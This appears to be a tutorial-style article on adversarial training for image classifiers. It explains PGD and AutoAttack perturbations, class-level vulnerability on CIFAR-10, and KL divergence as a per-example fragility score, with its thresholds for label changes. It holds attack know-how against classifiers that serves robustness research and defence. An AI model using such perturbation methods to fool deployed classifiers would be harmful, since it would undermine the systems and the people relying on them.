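# Output divergence between clean and perturbed inputs as a measure of example vulnerability in adversarial training

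## Adversarial training and why some examples are more fragile than others

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% ship. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the network's internal numbers, called parameters. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, or perturbed input, and the original is called the clean input.

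Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the perturbed pictures. It works up to a point, but some pictures stay easy to attack while others become much harder. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how fragile each training picture is, so that training can concentrate on the pictures that need it. One such measure is the divergence score, named after the statistical term for this kind of difference between two sets of probabilities. It compares the network's probabilities before and after the attack, and a large change means the picture is fragile.

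### How an attack finds a perturbed input

A network's last layer yields one raw number per class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose that the logits for a picture of a cat are 1.95 for "cat", 0.69 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities. Multiplying all three by ten would keep the classes in the same order but raise the probability of "cat" to almost exactly 1, so a network's confidence depends partly on the scale of its logits.

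Training also needs a single number for how wrong the network is on a picture. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is 0.36 when that probability is 0.7, 1.20 when it is 0.3, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Ordinary training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

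An attack instead leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels square, with three brightness values per pixel, from 0 to 255. The attacker's usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Each of the 3,072 brightness values may therefore move up or down by at most 8 levels, and all of them may move at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count an attack as successful only if the network classified the clean picture correctly, the altered picture is a valid image within the budget, and the network now gives a wrong class the highest score.

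The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

1. Start from the clean picture plus random noise that fits within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every brightness value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
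4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with x for the picture, y for its true label, θ for the parameters, α for the step size and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a total change of at most 8 levels. A brightness value of 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the gradient stays positive, seven steps would carry it to 109, but the projection limits it to 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full 8 levels.

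### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture, S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and E is the average over all pictures and labels. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current network, and makes one ordinary update on the perturbed versions. The update changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start afresh on the next batch.

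PGD only approximates the inner maximum for a network of useful size. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what an attacker can find by following gradients, but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out rare, much worse perturbations elsewhere in the budget. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

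Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so it depends on the attack used. That same network, which classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

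In 2020, Croce and Hein showed how much published evaluations had overstated robustness. They released AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop was larger than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, largely because of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.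 A network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so AutoAttack reversed the ranking of the two models.

AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness, though *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Even for the most robust model, the attack lowers accuracy by about 18 points, from 93.6% to 75.28%.

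### Unequal damage

Averages like these hide large differences between pictures. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained two mid-sized networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially, and broke the results down by class. The figures below are accuracies, converted from their error rates, for the two hardest and two easiest classes, with PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

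| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of cats does not explain why they are more vulnerable than ships. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the disparity as a fall in accuracy from about 89% to 17% for cats and from 96% to 59% for ships, or 72 and 37 points. Each fall compares an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on clean pictures with an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy under PGD is zero for every class, so it can't show which classes are more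 vulnerable. The 72 points for cats combine about 24 points lost on clean pictures through adversarial training and 48 lost to the attack. Within the adversarially trained network alone, cats still fare far worse, as roughly one in four of the cats it classifies correctly withstands the attack, compared with more than six in ten of the ships.

Adversarial training can favour some classes even though it treats every picture alike. Xu and colleagues studied this in a toy case with two equally numerous clouds of points, one compact and one spread out. The best straight boundary for clean points already makes more mistakes on the spread-out cloud. The best boundary under attack is placed as though the two centres were closer together, and they proved that this pushes it further into the spread-out cloud. Errors on clean points therefore rise for the hard class and fall for the easy one. Training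 improves average accuracy under attack by sacrificing accuracy on the class that was already difficult. The toy case doesn't fully match results on real pictures, because on CIFAR-10 the easy classes also lost some clean accuracy, though far less than the hard ones.

The pattern persists in newer networks. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, found "cat" to be the weakest class in 76% of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models trained by a wide range of methods. Models with higher overall robustness tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. Unlike Xu's measure, theirs is a guaranteed lower limit computed from the network's confidence without running an attack, and it concerns the Euclidean size of a change rather than its largest entry. Both measures still pick out "cat", which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the pictures themselves.

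Vulnerability can also vary within a class. A cat in clear profile and a cat curled up in shadow are unlikely to be equally easy to attack. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore considers images individually, separating "attackable" ones, which lie close to the boundary between classes, from "guarded" ones, which lie far from it. The number of guarded images grows during training, and if all images are weighted equally, the guarded ones can outweigh the few attackable ones. This matters because the network lacks the capacity to fit every perturbed image. In the paper's experiments, even large networks that easily fit all the clean training images hardly reached zero error on the perturbed ones within 100 passes through the data.

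If capacity is limited, it makes sense to devote more of it to the fragile pictures. Adversarial training can do this by reweighting, which multiplies each picture's loss by its own weight. Reweighting requires a measure of each picture's fragility. The 2020 method counts the PGD steps needed to make the network err, on the reasoning that a picture near the boundary takes fewer steps to misclassify. Fakorede and colleagues object that such a count can take only a few values and varies with the attack's starting point. Other candidates are the network's confidence in the true class, the margin by which that class leads its nearest rival, and the divergence score.

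### The divergence score

Let p be the network's output probabilities on the clean input and q its output probabilities on the perturbed version. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from one to the other:

D = KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The sum runs over all classes, and because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Take the cat picture from before, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship. Suppose that PGD changes the logits to 1.10, 1.79 and 0, which softmax turns into q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Then:

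- cat: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.593
- dog: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) = −0.220
- ship: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0

The divergence score is 0.373 nats, and the predicted label has changed from cat to dog. If the attack had moved the output only to q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the label would have stayed cat and the score would have been 0.027 nats, about a fourteenth as much.

Single terms can be negative, as the one for "dog" is, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two outputs are identical. Each term is multiplied by the clean probability, so classes with high probability on the clean picture dominate the sum. The order of p and q also matters, and swapping them in the example gives 0.405. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a cat that the network confidently classifies as a dog both before and after the attack scores close to zero. Since q comes from a particular attack, the score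 depends on that attack, just as robust accuracy does.

Training methods sought to reduce the divergence between clean and perturbed outputs before it was used to score how vulnerable each example is. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, defined local distributional smoothness as the negative of the largest KL divergence that a small change to the input could produce. Because this measure needs no labels, they could increase it on unlabelled data as well. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which adds the difference between clean and perturbed outputs to adversarial training as a penalty. They argued that robust error is the sum of the errors on clean inputs and the correct answers that lie within an attacker's reach of the decision boundary,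 and the penalty addresses the second part. Fakorede and colleagues (2023) made the divergence an explicit measure of vulnerability. Their method, Vulnerability-aware Instance Reweighting (VIR), computes the KL divergence for each image and, without taking a gradient through it, uses it to help set the weight of that image's loss.

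## Computing the divergence score for one example

An image's score depends on how it is perturbed, which divergence is used and how far the network has been trained. For VIR, Fakorede and colleagues perturb the image with ten steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using the same step size and budget as Mądry and colleagues. They then compute KL(p‖q), where p is the network's output on the clean image and q is its output on the perturbed one. Different choices can produce very different scores for the same image.

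### Choosing the perturbation

Random noise is a poor test of fragility, although it takes the least computation of any perturbation because it needs no gradients. An image has thousands of brightness values, and the network's output reacts strongly to only a few combinations of changes in them, which random noise mostly misses. Miyato and colleagues saw this effect in training on two synthetic datasets, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Training a network to keep its output steady under random perturbations produced a convincing decision boundary on only one of the datasets, while training it to keep its output steady in the direction of greatest change produced one on both. They call the second method virtual adversarial training, "virtual" because finding that direction doesn't require the true label.

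PGD searches harder, over several steps, and needs a loss to increase. Three are common:

- Cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class.
- KL divergence moves the output away from the clean output, in whichever way is easiest.
- The margin loss raises the highest wrong logit relative to the logit of the true class.

Only the KL attack ignores the label, which matters for pictures that the network already gets wrong. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, a cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of "cat" further, and the output may hardly change. A KL attack may instead raise the probability of "cat", and so produce a large divergence by correcting the mistake. The KL attack also can't start from the clean picture. The divergence there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Adding a little random noise to the picture before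 the attack starts solves this.

TRADES normally uses the KL attack. *SORA* (2026) describes the usual attack as ten steps of PGD with KL in place of cross-entropy. The attack doesn't have to match the training loss, though. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses the same ten-step attack for TRADES and standard adversarial training to make the comparison fair.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested how much the attack loss matters. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each of the three losses under both training methods. They measured robust accuracy first with 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss and then with a stronger set of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack.

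| Training method | Attack loss in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Robust accuracy, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Standard | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% |

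Standard training with the margin loss gave the best result against PGD and almost the worst against the stronger attacks, a drop of 5.9 points. With 500,000 extra training images, the drop was 6.35 points. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking. Under TRADES, cross-entropy was 0.85 points ahead of KL on CIFAR-10 alone, but KL was about half a point ahead with the extra images. Neither gap is large, since ten repeats of the standard method varied by about a quarter of a point.

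The experiment compared losses for training a network, so it doesn't show which one gives the most useful fragility score. With any loss, the score is only a lower bound on the largest divergence within the budget, and a failed attack (covered in a later section) makes a fragile image look safe. Using enough attack steps helps. Gowal and colleagues used ten in training and found no significant improvement with more, but they warn that using fewer than seven often leads to gradient masking.

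In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a newer attack that increases the sum of cross-entropy and KL. They want to avoid what they call pseudo-attacks, which raise the loss but leave the predicted label unchanged. The combined loss makes pseudo-attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out, since both terms can rise while the top class stays the same.

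### The worst direction for a small change

For very small changes, the divergence has a formula that gives the worst direction without a long search. The formula also explains much of how the score behaves. Here x is the clean picture and r is the change. In Miyato's local distributional smoothness, r may have any Euclidean length up to ε.

At r = 0 the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its slope is zero too. In a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its successive derivatives, the first term that remains is the quadratic one:

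KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence, with a row and a column for every brightness value. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries.

H has a simpler form. Only the part −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ(x+r) of the divergence depends on r. Let gₖ be the gradient of ln pₖ with respect to the picture. The second derivative of −ln pₖ is gₖgₖᵀ − (∇²pₖ)/pₖ. Multiplying by pₖ and adding over the classes turns the last part into the second derivative of Σₖ pₖ. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is zero, which leaves

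H = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information. They usually compute it with respect to a model's parameters, and here it is with respect to the input. Wei and colleagues show that for a softmax output it equals the variance of the logits' gradients, with the clean probabilities as weights. In terms of the logits themselves, if dₖ is the change in logit k, then

KL ≈ ½ [ Σₖ pₖdₖ² − (Σₖ pₖdₖ)² ]

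This is half the weighted variance of the logit changes. If every logit rises by the same amount, the output probabilities don't change and the variance is zero.

For the earlier cat example, the approximation gives 0.304, compared with an exact score of 0.373. The attack changed the logits by −0.85 for "cat", +1.10 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", and the clean probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Weighted by these probabilities, the mean change is −0.375 and the mean squared change is 0.748, so the variance is 0.607, and the approximation is half of that. For the milder attack, which left the label as "cat", the approximation gives 0.024, compared with an exact score of 0.027.

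Finding the worst direction is now a standard problem in linear algebra. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Among all changes of length ε, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ gives the largest divergence, ½ε²λ. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) points out that the worst change always has the full allowed length ε because rᵀHr is never negative.

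The same algebra shows why random noise produces so little divergence. With ten classes, H is a sum over ten gradients whose weighted sum is zero, so at most nine of its 3,072 eigenvalues are above zero. The average of rᵀHr over random directions is ε² times the average eigenvalue. Random noise therefore produces, on average, at most 9/3,072 (about 1/341) of the divergence from the worst perturbation of the same length.

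Computing all the eigenvectors of a matrix this size for every picture would take far too long, so Miyato and colleagues used power iteration:

1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute Hd, without ever building H, by taking the gradient of the KL divergence at a tiny step ξd from the clean picture and dividing by ξ.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as needed.
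4. Set r = εd.

Step 2 works because the gradient is zero at the clean picture and grows in proportion to H nearby. The repetition works because any d is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H scales each part by its own eigenvalue. If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and d starts with equal parts of both, their ratio is 4 to 1 after one round, 16 to 1 after two, and 64 to 1 after three. Miyato and colleagues found that rounds beyond the first made little difference.

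The method finds the worst direction d only up to its sign, because rᵀHr is the same for d and −d. The true divergence usually differs between the two. For example, if a two-class network gives the true class a logit 2 higher than the other, lowering this margin to 1 gives a divergence of 0.067 and raising it to 3 gives 0.041, while the quadratic formula gives 0.052 for both. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore compute the divergence for both signs and keep the larger. They also proved that, in two-class logistic regression, a small enough step in the worst direction always leads towards the decision boundary.

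Wei and colleagues avoid the iteration. Since H is built from only K gradients, one per class, they can compute its largest eigenvector exactly from a K × K matrix (10 × 10 for CIFAR-10). They then change every brightness value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the eigenvector. This step is an approximation, because the eigenvector is the worst direction for a given Euclidean length, not for a limit on the largest single change.

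All these methods depend on the change being small. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, regard this as the main weakness of virtual adversarial training, since it limits the search to points close to each image. The usual CIFAR-10 budget isn't small. If all 3,072 values move by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is 1.74, more than three times the 128/255 that Gowal and colleagues allow when they limit the Euclidean length directly. At that distance, PGD is the safer way to get a score because it recomputes the gradient at every step. Suzuki and Sato note that with a larger budget, the perturbed input may cross the true boundary between classes, in which case the output should change and a high divergence doesn't show that the network is wrong.

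### Choosing the divergence

KL(p‖q), with the clean output first, is the usual choice. *SORA* uses this order in the TRADES loss, but Gowal and colleagues put the perturbed output first. The order hardly matters for small changes in the output, because both versions have the same quadratic approximation, but it can reverse a ranking of examples when the changes are large.

The table compares the two orders with two symmetric alternatives. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes the average of p and q, computes the KL divergence from each to that average, and averages the two results. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

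| Clean output → perturbed output | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) → (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.373 | 0.405 | 0.093 | 0.40 |
| (0.99, 0.01) → (0.5, 0.5) | 0.637 | 1.614 | 0.193 | 0.49 |
| (0.5, 0.5) → (0.01, 0.99) | 1.614 | 0.637 | 0.193 | 0.49 |

The attack changes a confident output to an even split in the second row and does the reverse in the third. KL(p‖q) is large when the perturbed output gives very low probability to a class that had substantial probability in the clean output, so by this measure the third picture is two and a half times as fragile as the second. KL(q‖p) is large when a class goes from very low to substantial probability, so it reverses the ranking. The symmetric measures give both pictures the same score.

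The measures also differ in range. Neither form of KL has an upper limit, so one image can score many times higher than the rest. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), and total variation never exceeds 1. For small changes in the output, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two rank examples differently only when some changes are large.

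Another option is the squared distance between the logits before and after the attack. This skips the softmax, which can shrink the difference when predictions are very confident. The program should first subtract the average change across the classes from each logit's change, so that a uniform rise in all the logits doesn't affect the score.

KL divergence and logit distance are closely related. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that KL has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is a squared error between the clean and perturbed logit differences, weighted by pⱼpₖ for each pair of classes j and k, where p is the vector of clean probabilities. The other is a cross-entropy with p as its target.

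The cross-entropy part trains only the perturbed output. Its gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is q − p. For the cat this is −0.4 for "cat", +0.4 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", so a training step raises the perturbed logit for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog". The squared-error part trains only the clean output. Its gradient with respect to the clean logits is pⱼ(ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) − D), where D is the divergence. This comes to about +0.33, −0.29 and −0.04 for the same three classes, so a training step lowers the clean logit for "cat" and raises the one for "dog". Minimizing KL therefore also pulls the clean output towards the mistaken one, and TRADES relies on its ordinary loss on clean pictures to counter this.

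If the program treats p as a fixed number, the squared-error part contributes nothing to training. Miyato and colleagues fixed p in this way and found that their networks did better on new data. In *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2025), Cui, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed teacher. Restoring the squared-error part raised a student's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 71.03% to 71.60%. Whether p is fixed doesn't affect VIR, which uses only the value of the divergence.

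The sum of the two losses has the same gradients as the KL divergence but a different value. For the cat, the squared-error part is 0.30 and the cross-entropy part is 1.18, which add up to 1.48, while the KL divergence is 0.373. The sum therefore can't replace the score, but the squared-error part alone approximates it, since it is the half-variance formula derived above.

The 2025 paper also raises the weights pⱼpₖ, which are tiny when the network is confident, to the power 0.4 to make them more even. With two classes, a picture with a logit margin of 2 normally has about 313 times the weight of one with a margin of 8, but only about 10 times after the change. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.20% with the original decoupled loss. It rose to 30.42% when the squared error could also train the perturbed output, to 31.70% with the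 more even weights, and to 31.91% with weights based on class averages. Most of the gain came from weakening the influence of confidence. These results concern KL as a training loss, but the same weights determine how high a confident picture can score.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The score depends on both the picture and the checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. Scores from very early checkpoints provide little information about a picture's vulnerability. A network that has barely started training cannot yet tell the classes apart, so it gives them all about the same probability whatever the picture shows. As a result, p and q are nearly equal and every score is close to zero. On Miyato and colleagues' synthetic data, the average worst-case divergence began near zero, then rose quickly under ordinary training and slowly under virtual adversarial training.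 Fakorede and colleagues delay their weighting for a similar reason.

Adversarial training can recompute the scores for every batch with the current network, as VIR does. A one-time ranking of a dataset needs the same checkpoint for every image, because logits tend to grow during training, which puts scores from different stages on different scales. An adversarially trained network is the better choice, because an ordinarily trained one misclassifies almost every attacked image, and its scores mostly measure how far the output moved after the predicted label had already changed.

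Both outputs also have to come from the network in the same state. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and can produce a divergence even without an attack. Osada and colleagues list dropout among the perturbations that similar methods apply on purpose. A simple check is to score a clean picture against an identical copy, which should give exactly zero.

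### The extra cost

A forward pass computes the network's output for a picture, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ten steps of PGD take ten of each, and the training update on the perturbed picture takes one more of each, for a total of 22. The update's forward pass already provides q, so the score adds only one pass to the 22, a forward pass on the clean picture to compute p. TRADES already computes the clean output, so the score adds almost no computation there.

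Outside adversarial training, the attack is the main computation. Virtual adversarial training takes less computation than PGD, since it needs at most three pairs of forward and backward passes, including the training update. The exact method of Wei and colleagues needs a gradient for every class, which is manageable for ten classes but takes much more computation for a hundred or more.

### Confidence and the scale of the logits

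With only two classes, the variance formula becomes very simple. Let p be the probability of the true class and s the change in the logit margin. Then

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s²

Miyato and colleagues derived the same expression for logistic regression, where s is ε times the length of the weight vector. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, at 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at p = 0.88 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The same shift in the logits therefore produces a much lower score when the network is confident.

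A low score can mean that the attack hardly moved the logits, or that it moved them a long way in a region where the probabilities barely change. The scale of the logits determines how much of a network's output lies in that region. In the table below, an attack halves the logit margin, and each row scales all the logits by a different factor.

| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Probability of the true class | Exact KL | ½p(1 − p)s² |
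|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.731 → 0.622 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 2 → 1 | 0.881 → 0.731 | 0.067 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 4 → 2 | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 8 → 4 | 0.9997 → 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

The four networks make the same decision on every possible picture, so they are equally easy to fool. Yet the score rises from 0.026 to 0.073 and then falls to 0.016. The larger shift raises the score at first, but then p(1 − p) shrinks faster than s² grows. In the last row, the quadratic formula gives only about a sixth of the exact value.

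The usual way to adjust the scale is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. If one network's logits are exactly four times another's, T = 4 restores the score from 0.016 to 0.067. Real networks never differ by an exact factor, but researchers can choose a temperature for each network so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on pictures kept out of training. This removes an overall difference in confidence and makes the average scores easier to compare.

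A single temperature can't correct confidence that is too high on some images and too low on others, because it divides every image's logits by the same number. It also can't improve a perturbed image that a weak attack has already produced.

The temperature also changes what the score measures. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, showed that minimizing KL amounts to matching logits when the temperature is high and to matching labels as it approaches zero. The scores behave similarly. As the temperature approaches zero, the score approaches zero for pictures that keep their label and grows without limit for those that lose it. At a high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, so p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 for every picture and differences in the score depend only on the logit shift. The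 scores also shrink in proportion to 1/T². *LTD* (2021) cites the same rule for the gradients of KL in distillation, where the standard remedy is to multiply the loss by T². Multiplying the score by T² likewise keeps it at a usable size. At T = 4, a fall in the margin from 2 to 1 gives a corrected score of 0.12, close to the limit of 0.125 for very high temperatures.

The temperature can change which of two pictures looks more fragile. Suppose an attack lowers one picture's logit margin from 2 to 1 and another's from 0.3 to −0.3, which changes the second picture's label. At T = 1, the first picture scores 0.067 and the second 0.045. At T = 0.25, which multiplies the logits by four, the first scores 0.016 and the second 0.644. Leaving the temperature at 1 doesn't avoid the problem, because the ranking then depends on the scale the logits reached in training.

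## How much divergence it takes to change the predicted label

An attack on a correctly classified picture succeeds only if another class ends up with the highest probability. The divergence score measures the change in the whole output, so two pictures can have the same score even if only one picture's label changed. But each picture has a threshold score below which the predicted label can't have changed. This threshold depends only on the two highest probabilities in the picture's clean output.

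### Deriving the threshold

Let p₁ and p₂ be the highest and second-highest clean probabilities, and let q₁ and q₂ be the perturbed probabilities of the same two classes. The threshold is the smallest KL(p‖q) at which q₂ can equal or exceed q₁.

To find it, treat the top two classes as a pair. The divergence is exactly the sum of a between-groups part, which measures how probability moves among the pair as a whole and the other classes, and a within-pair part, which measures how the split between the top two changes. Neither can be negative. If the top class has a share r = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the pair's probability before the attack and r′ = q₁/(q₁ + q₂) after it, the within-pair part is

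(p₁ + p₂) × [ r ln(r/r′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r′)) ]

The between-groups part is zero if the attack leaves the pair's total and every other class unchanged. The within-pair part is zero when r′ = r and grows as r′ moves away from r. Since r is above ½, the top class loses its lead over the runner-up only if r′ falls to ½ or lower, and the smallest such change is to exactly ½. Substituting r′ = ½ gives

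Threshold = p₁ ln( 2p₁/(p₁ + p₂) ) + p₂ ln( 2p₂/(p₁ + p₂) )

The value rises as p₂ falls, so any class below the runner-up would need a larger divergence to take the lead.

For the cat picture, the clean output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the nearest tie is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which gives a threshold of 0.147 nats. The attack that changed the label to "dog" produced a divergence of 0.373 nats. The milder attack produced a divergence of 0.027 nats, less than a fifth of the threshold, so the label had to stay "cat".

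The smallest divergence that can change the predicted label is close to zero when the top two classes are almost equally probable. It approaches its upper limit of ln 2, about 0.693, as the top probability approaches 1. A divergence of 0.7 is above that limit, so it can't rule out a label change for any picture.

### A simpler bound

Pinsker's inequality, a lower bound that is easier to remember, states that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a short proof that also groups outcomes. The proof separates outcomes that lose probability from those that gain it and drops the divergence within each group, which reduces the problem to two classes.

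To change the label, an attack has to close the gap p₁ − p₂. As Hayes (2020) showed in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, this takes a total variation distance of at least half the gap. Pinsker's inequality then gives

KL ≥ (p₁ − p₂)² / 2

*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses the same inequality to compare two classifiers on one image. If the divergence between their outputs is less than half the square of one classifier's probability margin, both predict the same class. The bound holds for either order of p and q because total variation is symmetric.

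The bound is weak when the other classes hold much of the probability. If the top two classes have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the bound is 0.005, but the exact threshold is 0.017. Dividing the bound by p₁ + p₂ removes most of this difference, and the result never exceeds the exact threshold.

| Clean output | Threshold for KL(p‖q) | Pinsker bound | Threshold for KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
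| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.511 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.637 | 0.480 | 1.614 |

The thresholds for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.45) differ by a factor of more than 70. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the top class on both pictures, with a divergence of 0.1 on each. The more confident output falls from 0.9 to about 0.72 and keeps its label, while the less confident one falls from 0.55 to about 0.33 and its label changes.

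### Guarantees against every attack

Most published versions of this threshold come from work on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label becomes the prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves how far the vote shares have to move, measured by Rényi divergence, before the predicted label can change. Rényi divergence is a family of measures with a parameter α that approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. The proof first shows that the top two classes tie in the nearest output with a different predicted label, then solves for the remaining probabilities.

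Li and colleagues put the perturbed output first, which is the reverse of the order in the divergence score. Hayes worked out the KL case for that order:

KL(q‖p) ≥ −ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² )

This gives the last column of the table. Unlike the threshold for KL(p‖q), this threshold has no upper limit, so a score and its threshold need to use the same order of p and q.

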